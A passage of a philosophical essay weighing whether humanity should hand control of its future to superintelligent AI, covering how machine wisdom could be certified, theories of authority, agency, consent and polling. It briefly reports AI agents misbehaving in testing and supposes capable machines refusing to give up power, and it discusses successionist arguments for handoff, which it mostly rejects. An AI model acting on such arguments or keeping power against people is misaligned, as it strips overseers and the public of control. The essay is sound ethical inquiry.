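Such cases cannot show that machines will never behave better than people. The Hugging Face agents were taking a hacking test, and nobody had built them to govern. Their behaviour is evidence about one company's training methods in 2026, and developers may find better ones. OpenAI also caught the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra during testing, before the public could use the model. Developers can correct the faults they find, but they may not find them all, and better behaviour in later tests would not by itself show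 good judgement about humanity's future.

### Who certifies the machine

If human judgement is too poor to decide humanity's future, people must still rely on it to certify that a machine is wise enough to decide instead. This verification problem can sometimes be overcome. For example, people who know no medicine can choose a good surgeon by finding out how many of each surgeon's patients recover. A similar approach can work for moral judgement only if recognising a good judge is easier than judging well.

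One proposal is to give machines small decisions first and see how they do. A machine that made mistakes 1 per cent of the time would have only about a 5 per cent chance (0.99<sup>300</sup>) of making 300 decisions without one, so a machine that does this probably has a lower error rate on such decisions. This record is useful evidence that the machine is competent and stays within its limits, because people can often see when a company loses money or an agent breaks a rule.

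A machine's track record is poor evidence of moral insight, because someone has to mark each decision as right or wrong and will use present moral standards. If a machine had advised the Roman Senate to free the slaves, the senators would have marked that advice as wrong. Even 300 sound decisions about staffing and budgets would not show how a machine would decide whether humanity should continue.

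Another proposal is to compare the answers of systems that different companies have built. Suppose three systems each have a 70 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. They will all be right 34.3 per cent of the time and all wrong 2.7 per cent of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 93 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they are still right only 70 per cent of the time when they agree.

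People can use agreement between AI systems as evidence without knowing the right answer themselves, but they still have to judge whether the systems are really independent. The models that Cheung and colleagues tested came from three companies but shared a bias towards inaction, so anyone who took their agreement as a sign of truth would have been misled. Agreement between systems trained on different text and by different methods would be better evidence, although any systems that learned from human writing could share errors common to nearly all of it.

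Bentham's Bulldog also proposes tests of philosophical skill. He thinks current models do philosophy better than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students. People can often recognise philosophy that is better than they could write, so human philosophers could identify AIs that are somewhat better philosophers than they are. Those AIs would then assess the next generation, and so on, in what he calls an escalating ladder. At each stage, the assessors would mark the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agreed with the conclusion.

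This plan needs only a little human judgement at the start. But if each of ten steps had an independent 95 per cent chance of choosing a truly better philosopher, all ten would succeed only about 60 per cent of the time. A later generation might correct an earlier mistake, or inherit it and defend it more skilfully. Training AIs to impress philosophers could also make them more persuasive without making them right more often. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the best possible Kantian and the best possible utilitarian might be equally skilled and never agree.

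People are already trying to improve AI philosophy. *AI philosophy competition* describes a contest, organised by Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley with funding from Forethought, that accepts entries until 31 October 2026. The committee awarding the prizes will also have to decide what good philosophy is.

The researcher Carl Shulman proposes training many superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways. Some might rely more on intuitions or give more weight to simple theories than others. People would find out which AIs did best in subjects where answers can be checked, such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask those AIs the moral questions. This plan comes closer than the others to avoiding circular reasoning, because people wouldn't need to make a moral judgement to choose the AIs.

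The argument that machines would judge better assumes that whatever works in forecasting also works in ethics. Nobody can check that assumption the way they can check a forecast, and Bentham's Bulldog accepts that it may be false. Two AIs could predict elections and prove theorems equally well while one cared only about total happiness and the other thought some acts were wrong whatever their results. Their success would show that both reasoned well, but not which had started from the right moral beliefs. He thinks there is only about a 60 per cent chance that AIs could, even in principle, discover the right answers to important moral questions, though he thinks even imperfect ones would probably come closer than people.

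AIs will often have to extend human concepts to new situations, and Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, wants them to do so in ways that people would endorse on reflection. This standard still relies on human judgement, and it fits the more modest view that people judge simple cases well and can use those cases to test a guide for harder ones. Someone who thought that even careful human reflection was worthless would have to reject Carlsmith's standard, but would have no other way to tell whether a machine was wise.

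The difficulty is greatest when a machine reaches a conclusion that people find appalling. Suppose one passed every test and then advised humanity to die out. Bentham's Bulldog says that a sufficiently wrong answer can be evidence of bad reasoning, such as an AI's conclusion that the Earth is flat. Treating this advice the same way would mean that any machine that gave it would fail, while accepting it would mean trusting tests that nobody had checked on such a question. People could ask the machine for its reasons, but they would have to judge those reasons themselves.

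## What human agency is worth, and who has the right to decide

Even if people had excellent evidence that a machine judged moral questions better than they did, they would still have to ask whether it had the right to rule them. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the American philosopher David Estlund replies to anyone who claims power because of superior wisdom, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the assumption that whoever knows best may give the orders the "expert/boss fallacy".

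### Estlund on experts and bosses

Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people are better at recognising which ones. He denies that this entitles them to power over everyone else. He thinks that rulers need a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and that no way of picking out the wise meets this standard. Even if highly educated voters made better decisions on average, critics could reasonably suspect them of sharing biases that nobody had noticed.

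People could have the same suspicion about machines that a few companies trained on similar text. Estlund's principle forbids imposing a handoff on reasonable people as long as they doubt that the machines are wise. It forbids imposed replacement even more clearly, because the case for replacement relies on claims about population ethics that many reasonable people reject.

Much depends on who counts as reasonable. Philosophers have argued about speciesism for half a century without settling the matter, so a successionist would find it hard to justify excluding everyone who favours human beings on the grounds that they are speciesists.

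Estlund holds that democracy has authority partly because it can be expected to decide better than a random choice would. If human judgement were no better than chance, his defence of democracy would fail. Even then, the machines would not gain democracy's authority, because they would still need a justification that reasonable people could accept.

One of Estlund's own examples gives some support to handoff. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders a passenger to help the injured, and he refuses to take orders from her. Estlund thinks she has authority over him anyway, because it would be wrong for him to reject that authority. A wise machine might have similar authority in a pandemic. But the attendant's authority is limited to the emergency and would not allow her to run the passengers' lives forever or tell them to stop having children.

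### Raz on authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a different test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On his view, the usual way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by deciding for yourself. For example, hikers already have reason to avoid avalanches, and they avoid more of them by obeying a rescue service that closes dangerous paths.

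This test is more favourable to handoff, because a machine that judged better than people could pass it on many subjects. But Raz thinks authority varies with the person and the subject. The government's authority on drug safety may not bind an expert pharmacologist, though it binds her neighbours. Similarly, machines might have authority over air traffic but not over which language a village teaches its children.

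Raz adds that authority extends only to matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. He also thinks people must be able to find out whether an authority is legitimate. The difficulty of certifying a wise machine therefore matters here too, because a machine that people could not check could not have authority over them, however wise it was.

Raz's test gives an uncertain answer about replacement. If a machine were reliably right about what people had reason to do, they would act better on their reasons by following its advice, even if it advised them to die out. But most people would say that in choosing whether to have children, deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly. If they are right, even a perfectly reliable machine would have no authority to end births.

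Critics such as the philosopher Stephen Darwall object that passing Raz's test does not give anyone a right to be obeyed. A man who would save more for retirement by following all of a financial adviser's instructions may be foolish to ignore her, but she can't demand that he obey. If Darwall is right, a wise machine would have a strong claim to be heard, but its wisdom would not give it the right to rule.

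### Choosing for oneself, even badly

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known account of why people should run their own lives even if others could run them better. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that people develop judgement and moral feeling only by making choices, much as they develop muscles only by using them. He accepted that others might guide a person along a good path and keep him from harm, but asked what that person would be worth as a human being.

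Mill then imagined automatons in human form that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try lawsuits and even say prayers. He thought replacing the men and women of his day with them would be a considerable loss, even though he considered those people "starved specimens of what nature can and will produce". His automatons only did people's work, however, so the passage is not an answer to Shiller, whose artificial creatures would have rich lives of their own.

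Two years later, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill argued similarly that even a perfectly good and wise despot of "superhuman mental activity" would have a mentally passive people, because nobody thinks hard about questions they have no power to decide. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell also predicts that people will become more passive, handing over more and more of their work to machines, losing the ability to do it and then depending on the machines even more. His forecast may be wrong, since some people might use the extra free time to think.

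Agency may also be valuable apart from any skills it develops. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that each person has a special responsibility for making a success of their own life, which includes deciding what counts as success. A woman who chooses a mediocre career has exercised that responsibility, which she would not have done if a flawless adviser had placed her in a better one.

This value has to be weighed against the cost of mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that a person decides correctly, *m* the chance that a machine does, *V* the difference in value between a right and a wrong decision, and *A* the worth of deciding for oneself. It is better to decide for oneself when

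*A* > (*m* − *p*)*V*.

Suppose the person is right 60 per cent of the time and the machine 80 per cent. If *V*, the value of a right decision, is 100, then *A*, the value of deciding for oneself, must be more than 20 to justify leaving the decision to the person. If *V* is a million, *A* must be more than 200,000. Bentham's Bulldog relies on very large values of *V* when he argues for handing over decisions about the cosmos. A defender of agency can answer that *A* also grows with the importance of the decision, since people mind much more about choosing their own spouse than their own lunch. It is unclear whether *A* grows fast enough to outweigh the machine's greater accuracy.

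The argument from agency is also much stronger when people's mistakes harm themselves rather than others. Mill himself allowed society to interfere with conduct that harms others. If a wise machine could have ended the slave trade in 1600, the slave traders' interest in concluding for themselves that it was wrong would have been a terrible reason to wait. People who defend factory farming by appealing to human self-determination face the same objection.

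Mill did not extend self-government to everyone. He worked for the East India Company for most of his life and thought despotism over people he called barbarians was legitimate, provided that it improved them. Colonial rulers often claimed that their subjects judged badly, which is a reason to be wary of the claim now. Gadomski's *Migration and the Point of Self-Determination* draws on the anti-colonial struggles of the twentieth century to argue that self-determination is fundamentally a claim against hierarchy between groups. On that account, permanent rule by machines would wrong people even if the machines governed well, and permanent human rule over conscious machines would be open to the same objection.

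### Futures without self-determination

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher of technology Shannon Vallor (2024) argues that calling a system "superhuman" because it solves problems faster reduces being human to problem-solving. She says this leaves out consciousness, empathy and moral intelligence, and encourages people to think less of their own agency and autonomy.

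Vallor's objection does not depend on how many problems machines can solve, so it still applies even though they have become far more capable since 2024. But it does not show that people should keep control of any particular decision. A machine might be less than human in every way she mentions and still allocate hospital beds better than people do.

In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) objects to permanent rule by a benevolent AI. She writes that many people in San Francisco's AI industry regard it as one of the better outcomes available. Humanity would live on in comfort but no longer choose its own direction. She cannot see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. Her impression of the industry comes from three weeks of living in the city, but other people have defended the view she describes.

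In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander rejects successionism but thinks that machines in positions of control might serve human interests well. He considers the state a provider of services such as public order, so he thinks people can automate it for the same reason they might automate rubbish collection. He imagines a presidential election in which one candidate is a perfectly aligned AI that cannot lie, wants nothing for itself and agrees with you more than its human rivals do, and he asks why anyone would vote for the humans.

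Many people might well vote for the machine. But voters who elected it could presumably vote it out again, so they would still be choosing how they were governed. Alexander also describes a parliament in which each citizen's personal AI votes as she would if she were better informed, and she can override it at any time. That would give people more control than they have over present parliaments. Teslo objects to Alexander's most extreme proposal, in which people ask a godlike AI to arrange the world as it sees fit. Citizens also use a state to decide together which services they want and what they are willing to give up for them, so it is more than a provider of services.

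### Replies from the case for handoff

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that handoff would harm human beings by disenfranchising them, but he thinks the harm would be small. He first points out that people already delegate power to elected representatives. The comparison holds only while people can remove the machines from power, as voters can remove a government, and very capable machines might refuse to give it up.

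He also suggests that democratic participation may be valuable only as a means to good decisions. Children cannot vote, and nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer must approve which treatments are developed. But children grow up and get the vote, whereas people would never outgrow their inferiority to the machines. And although patients have little say in cancer research, doctors need their consent to treat them.

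The history of women's suffrage also counts against him. A single vote almost never decides a national election, so each woman who was denied one lost very little influence over the result. The exclusion was still unjust, and would have been even if men had governed wisely on women's behalf, because it marked women as people whose affairs were for others to settle.

He also replies that machines better than people at moral reasoning would know whether disenfranchising people was wrong, and would act accordingly. This misses Estlund's point, because a machine can know that people ought to consent without having their consent.

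His most serious reply concerns digital minds, conscious beings that exist in computers. He thinks nearly all future beings will be digital, and he cites a rough estimate by Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion of them for every human. If humans kept all the power, they might disenfranchise almost everyone. Even if a handoff had only a one-in-a-million chance of protecting these beings, the expected number helped would be a billion for every human who lost a vote.

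Surveys give some support to his fear of neglect. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey on what humanity should do if a large language model developed the capacity to suffer. Of the Americans surveyed, 67.9 per cent agreed that "we must ensure we don't cause unnecessary suffering", but only 50.4 per cent agreed that "we must respect their personhood". In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median estimate from 50 experts was that half of citizens would come to believe that digital minds should have basic protection from harm.

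These results are a strong reason to protect digital minds if they come to exist, but a weaker reason to give them control of everything. Most of them will exist only if someone creates them, so people could decide how to share power before creating a quadrillion new voters. If each digital mind had one vote, whoever owned the computers could also win any election by making more copies of a friendly mind. Federations already protect small groups by giving them more votes than their population alone would justify. Wyoming has as many senators as California, which has more than 60 times as many people. A similar arrangement could give digital minds a large say without letting them outvote humanity on its own survival.

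His arithmetic would also justify too much. If a tiny chance of helping a billion beings justifies taking away one person's vote, it would seem to justify taking away her liberty or her life too. Most people, including many who care a great deal about consequences, think rights place some limit on such calculations.

### Wrongdoers and the right to object

Critics of humanity may say that a species with its record has no standing to complain. Philosophers do recognise that people can lose standing in this way. G. A. Cohen argued in 2006 that people may be in no position to condemn a wrong if they helped to bring it about or have done something as bad themselves. A habitual liar who denounces someone else's lie invites the reply "Look who's talking", even if what he says is true.

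Such a reply takes away the liar's standing to criticise, but none of his other rights. If someone steals his car, he can object, and the police should still look for it. If pirates captured a slave trader and sold him into slavery, he would be a hypocrite to denounce slavery, but the pirates would still have wronged him. People who object to humanity's removal are likewise claiming protection for themselves, and their right to it does not depend on their having behaved well.

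People can forfeit some rights through wrongdoing, as convicted murderers forfeit their liberty, but only the guilty lose them, not the whole species.

The charge of hypocrisy has more force when it concerns animals. People who think they may kill pigs because pigs are less intelligent could not consistently object if more intelligent machines proposed to treat people the same way. They could, however, give up the principle that the more intelligent may do as they like to the less intelligent, and the machines would have no better right to act on it than people did.

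### Judging in one's own cause

People who vote to preserve humanity are judging a case in which they have an interest. Lawyers have long held that no one should be a judge in his own cause. In 1852 the House of Lords set aside a ruling by the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, because he owned shares in the canal company that had won the case. Nobody believed the shares had influenced him. The rule protects public trust as well as accuracy, so it can disqualify a judge who would have reached the right answer.

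The rule against judging one's own case can be followed only when someone else can hear it. When nobody can, courts apply the rule of necessity. In 1980 the United States Supreme Court had to decide whether Congress could block pay rises for federal judges. Every federal judge, including the justices, stood to gain or lose, but the justices heard the case because otherwise no court could have. They ruled for the judges on two of the four years in dispute and against them on the other two.

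In humanity's case, as in the one about judges' pay, removing every interested party would leave nobody to decide. Successionists and machines may be partial too, and even a machine with no interests of its own would have been built by people who have many. A better response to the parties' bias than removing them is to make them publish their reasons, hear the other side and refrain from any step they cannot reverse.

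The rule may not apply at all. It governs disputes between parties, so a woman deciding whether to have an operation does not violate it, although she has more at stake than anyone. If conscious machines do not yet exist, humanity's decision to continue is much like hers, because no rival is competing for its place. Bernard Williams's defence of loyalty to humanity fits this situation best. If conscious machines did exist and needed the same land and energy as people, there would be a dispute, and people could not fairly settle it alone.

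James Madison noticed a similar problem in ordinary politics. In *The Federalist* (1787), he wrote that legislators constantly decide questions, such as taxes and debts, in which they and their supporters have an interest. He would still have legislators make the laws, but in a large republic where many competing interests would make it hard for any one to dominate. That remedy works less well against a bias that nearly every voter shares.

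### Claims without votes

Animals have more to complain about than anyone, but they have no vote. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that if everyone whose interests a decision might affect should have a say in it, nearly everyone should have a say in nearly everything. He was writing about people, but his reasoning extends easily to any being with interests.

Since animals cannot vote, someone would have to speak for them. A conscientious trustee for chickens would demand that factory farms close. If people agreed, she would have little reason to call for the end of humanity. She would also want to know how the machines would treat chickens. If people refused for centuries to change, her case for removing them from power would become much stronger.

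The interests of future generations are hard to weigh in a decision about replacing humanity, because the decision determines who will exist in the future. Before a handoff, a government could consult an official like the commissioner Wales has had since 2016, whose job is to defend those interests. But later humans would probably be glad that humanity was preserved, and machines would probably be glad that they had replaced it, so neither group's approval can show which choice was right.

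### Who would in fact decide

So far, a few companies have made most of the decisions about advanced AI. Their leaders say they oppose handing control to AI. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, denied wanting humanity to give up its free will to AI (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, The Straits Times). The same article reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang warned against a "handover" of society, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman thought curing cancer would not justify the loss of all human agency.

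Amodei's argument resembles Estlund's. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he says that advocates of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but says that even if it is true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He thinks the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI. The Straits Times notes that in late 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would be the leaders and order humans around. That prediction helps to explain why people doubted him, though it was not an endorsement.

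Good intentions may not be enough to prevent a handoff of control to AI. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that AI companies know people do not want a handoff but have no workable alternative. He thinks the only plan that avoids one, and is not at least as likely to end badly, is not to build superintelligent machines. An employee of a leading AI company told Teslo that he did not prefer permanent rule by AI but could see no other outcome once superintelligence arrived. On this account, a handoff would result from many smaller choices, each of which saved someone time or money, without anyone ever choosing the handoff itself.

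Human control also has dangers. Alexander points out that would-be tyrants now need workers and soldiers, who can refuse to obey. If machines replaced both, the few people who commanded the machines could rule without anyone else's cooperation. He therefore suggests building AI soldiers that are loyal to democracy instead of to any person. This is a good reason to distinguish control by a few people from control by humanity as a whole. But soldiers who refuse to support a coup protect other people's right to decide, and they don't need the right to make policy to do so.

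### What the public has said

Opinion polls on these questions are weak evidence about whether replacement would be a loss, because people judge unfamiliar moral questions badly. The polls still matter as a record of what people are willing to accept, even if those people are mistaken.

Americans have consistently told pollsters they are wary of superintelligence. In September 2023 YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, and 63 per cent of voters said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*. The research company Public First found that only 23 per cent thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, and that 44 per cent had not known that leading AI companies were trying to create one.

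In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that would pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68 per cent supported it and 25 per cent opposed it. The question combined the pause with the ban, so the poll doesn't show how many people would have supported the ban alone.

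Other polls that month found that people wanted AI to slow down but not stop. In a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, very few wanted to stop AI completely (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). In an Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good and 13 per cent thought it would be bad (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

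People also want to stay in charge. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten American adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes another poll, in which 62 per cent saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction.

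One survey found much more sympathy for handing control to AI. Beliefnet reports that 41 per cent of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 would give an advanced AI system authority over most public policy decisions, and that 35 per cent would let one control the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths in war. This report is second-hand, and the results may depend heavily on how the questions were worded. Still, it suggests that not everyone shares Teslo's horror of such a future.

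None of these polls covered whether machines should replace humanity. The nearest evidence comes from Coleman and colleagues, whose participants thought extinction would be worse if it were painful but tended to consider it bad either way. That suggests many people would object to a painless extinction too, although the researchers did not ask about successors to humanity.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Both conditions must be met, so even a machine that every scientist considered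 safe would need the public's agreement.

The statement does not define "strong public buy-in" or specify whose buy-in is needed. All the polls above surveyed Americans, who are about 4 per cent of the world's population. Consent also requires that people know what they are agreeing to and be able to refuse, so a favourable poll is not enough. Since 44 per cent of people do not know what the companies are trying to build, the public has not given informed consent to it.

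Consent to replacement would be even harder to obtain. Democratic majorities may impose taxes on people who voted against them, but few people think a majority may forbid everyone to have children. When China limited most couples to one child, officials used fines, forced abortions and forced sterilisations, and many families still had more. If 99 per cent of people freely chose to have no children, the remaining 1 per cent, about 80 million people or nearly the population of Germany, could still continue the species. Humanity could therefore end by consent only if almost everyone agreed and the children of those who refused later agreed too.
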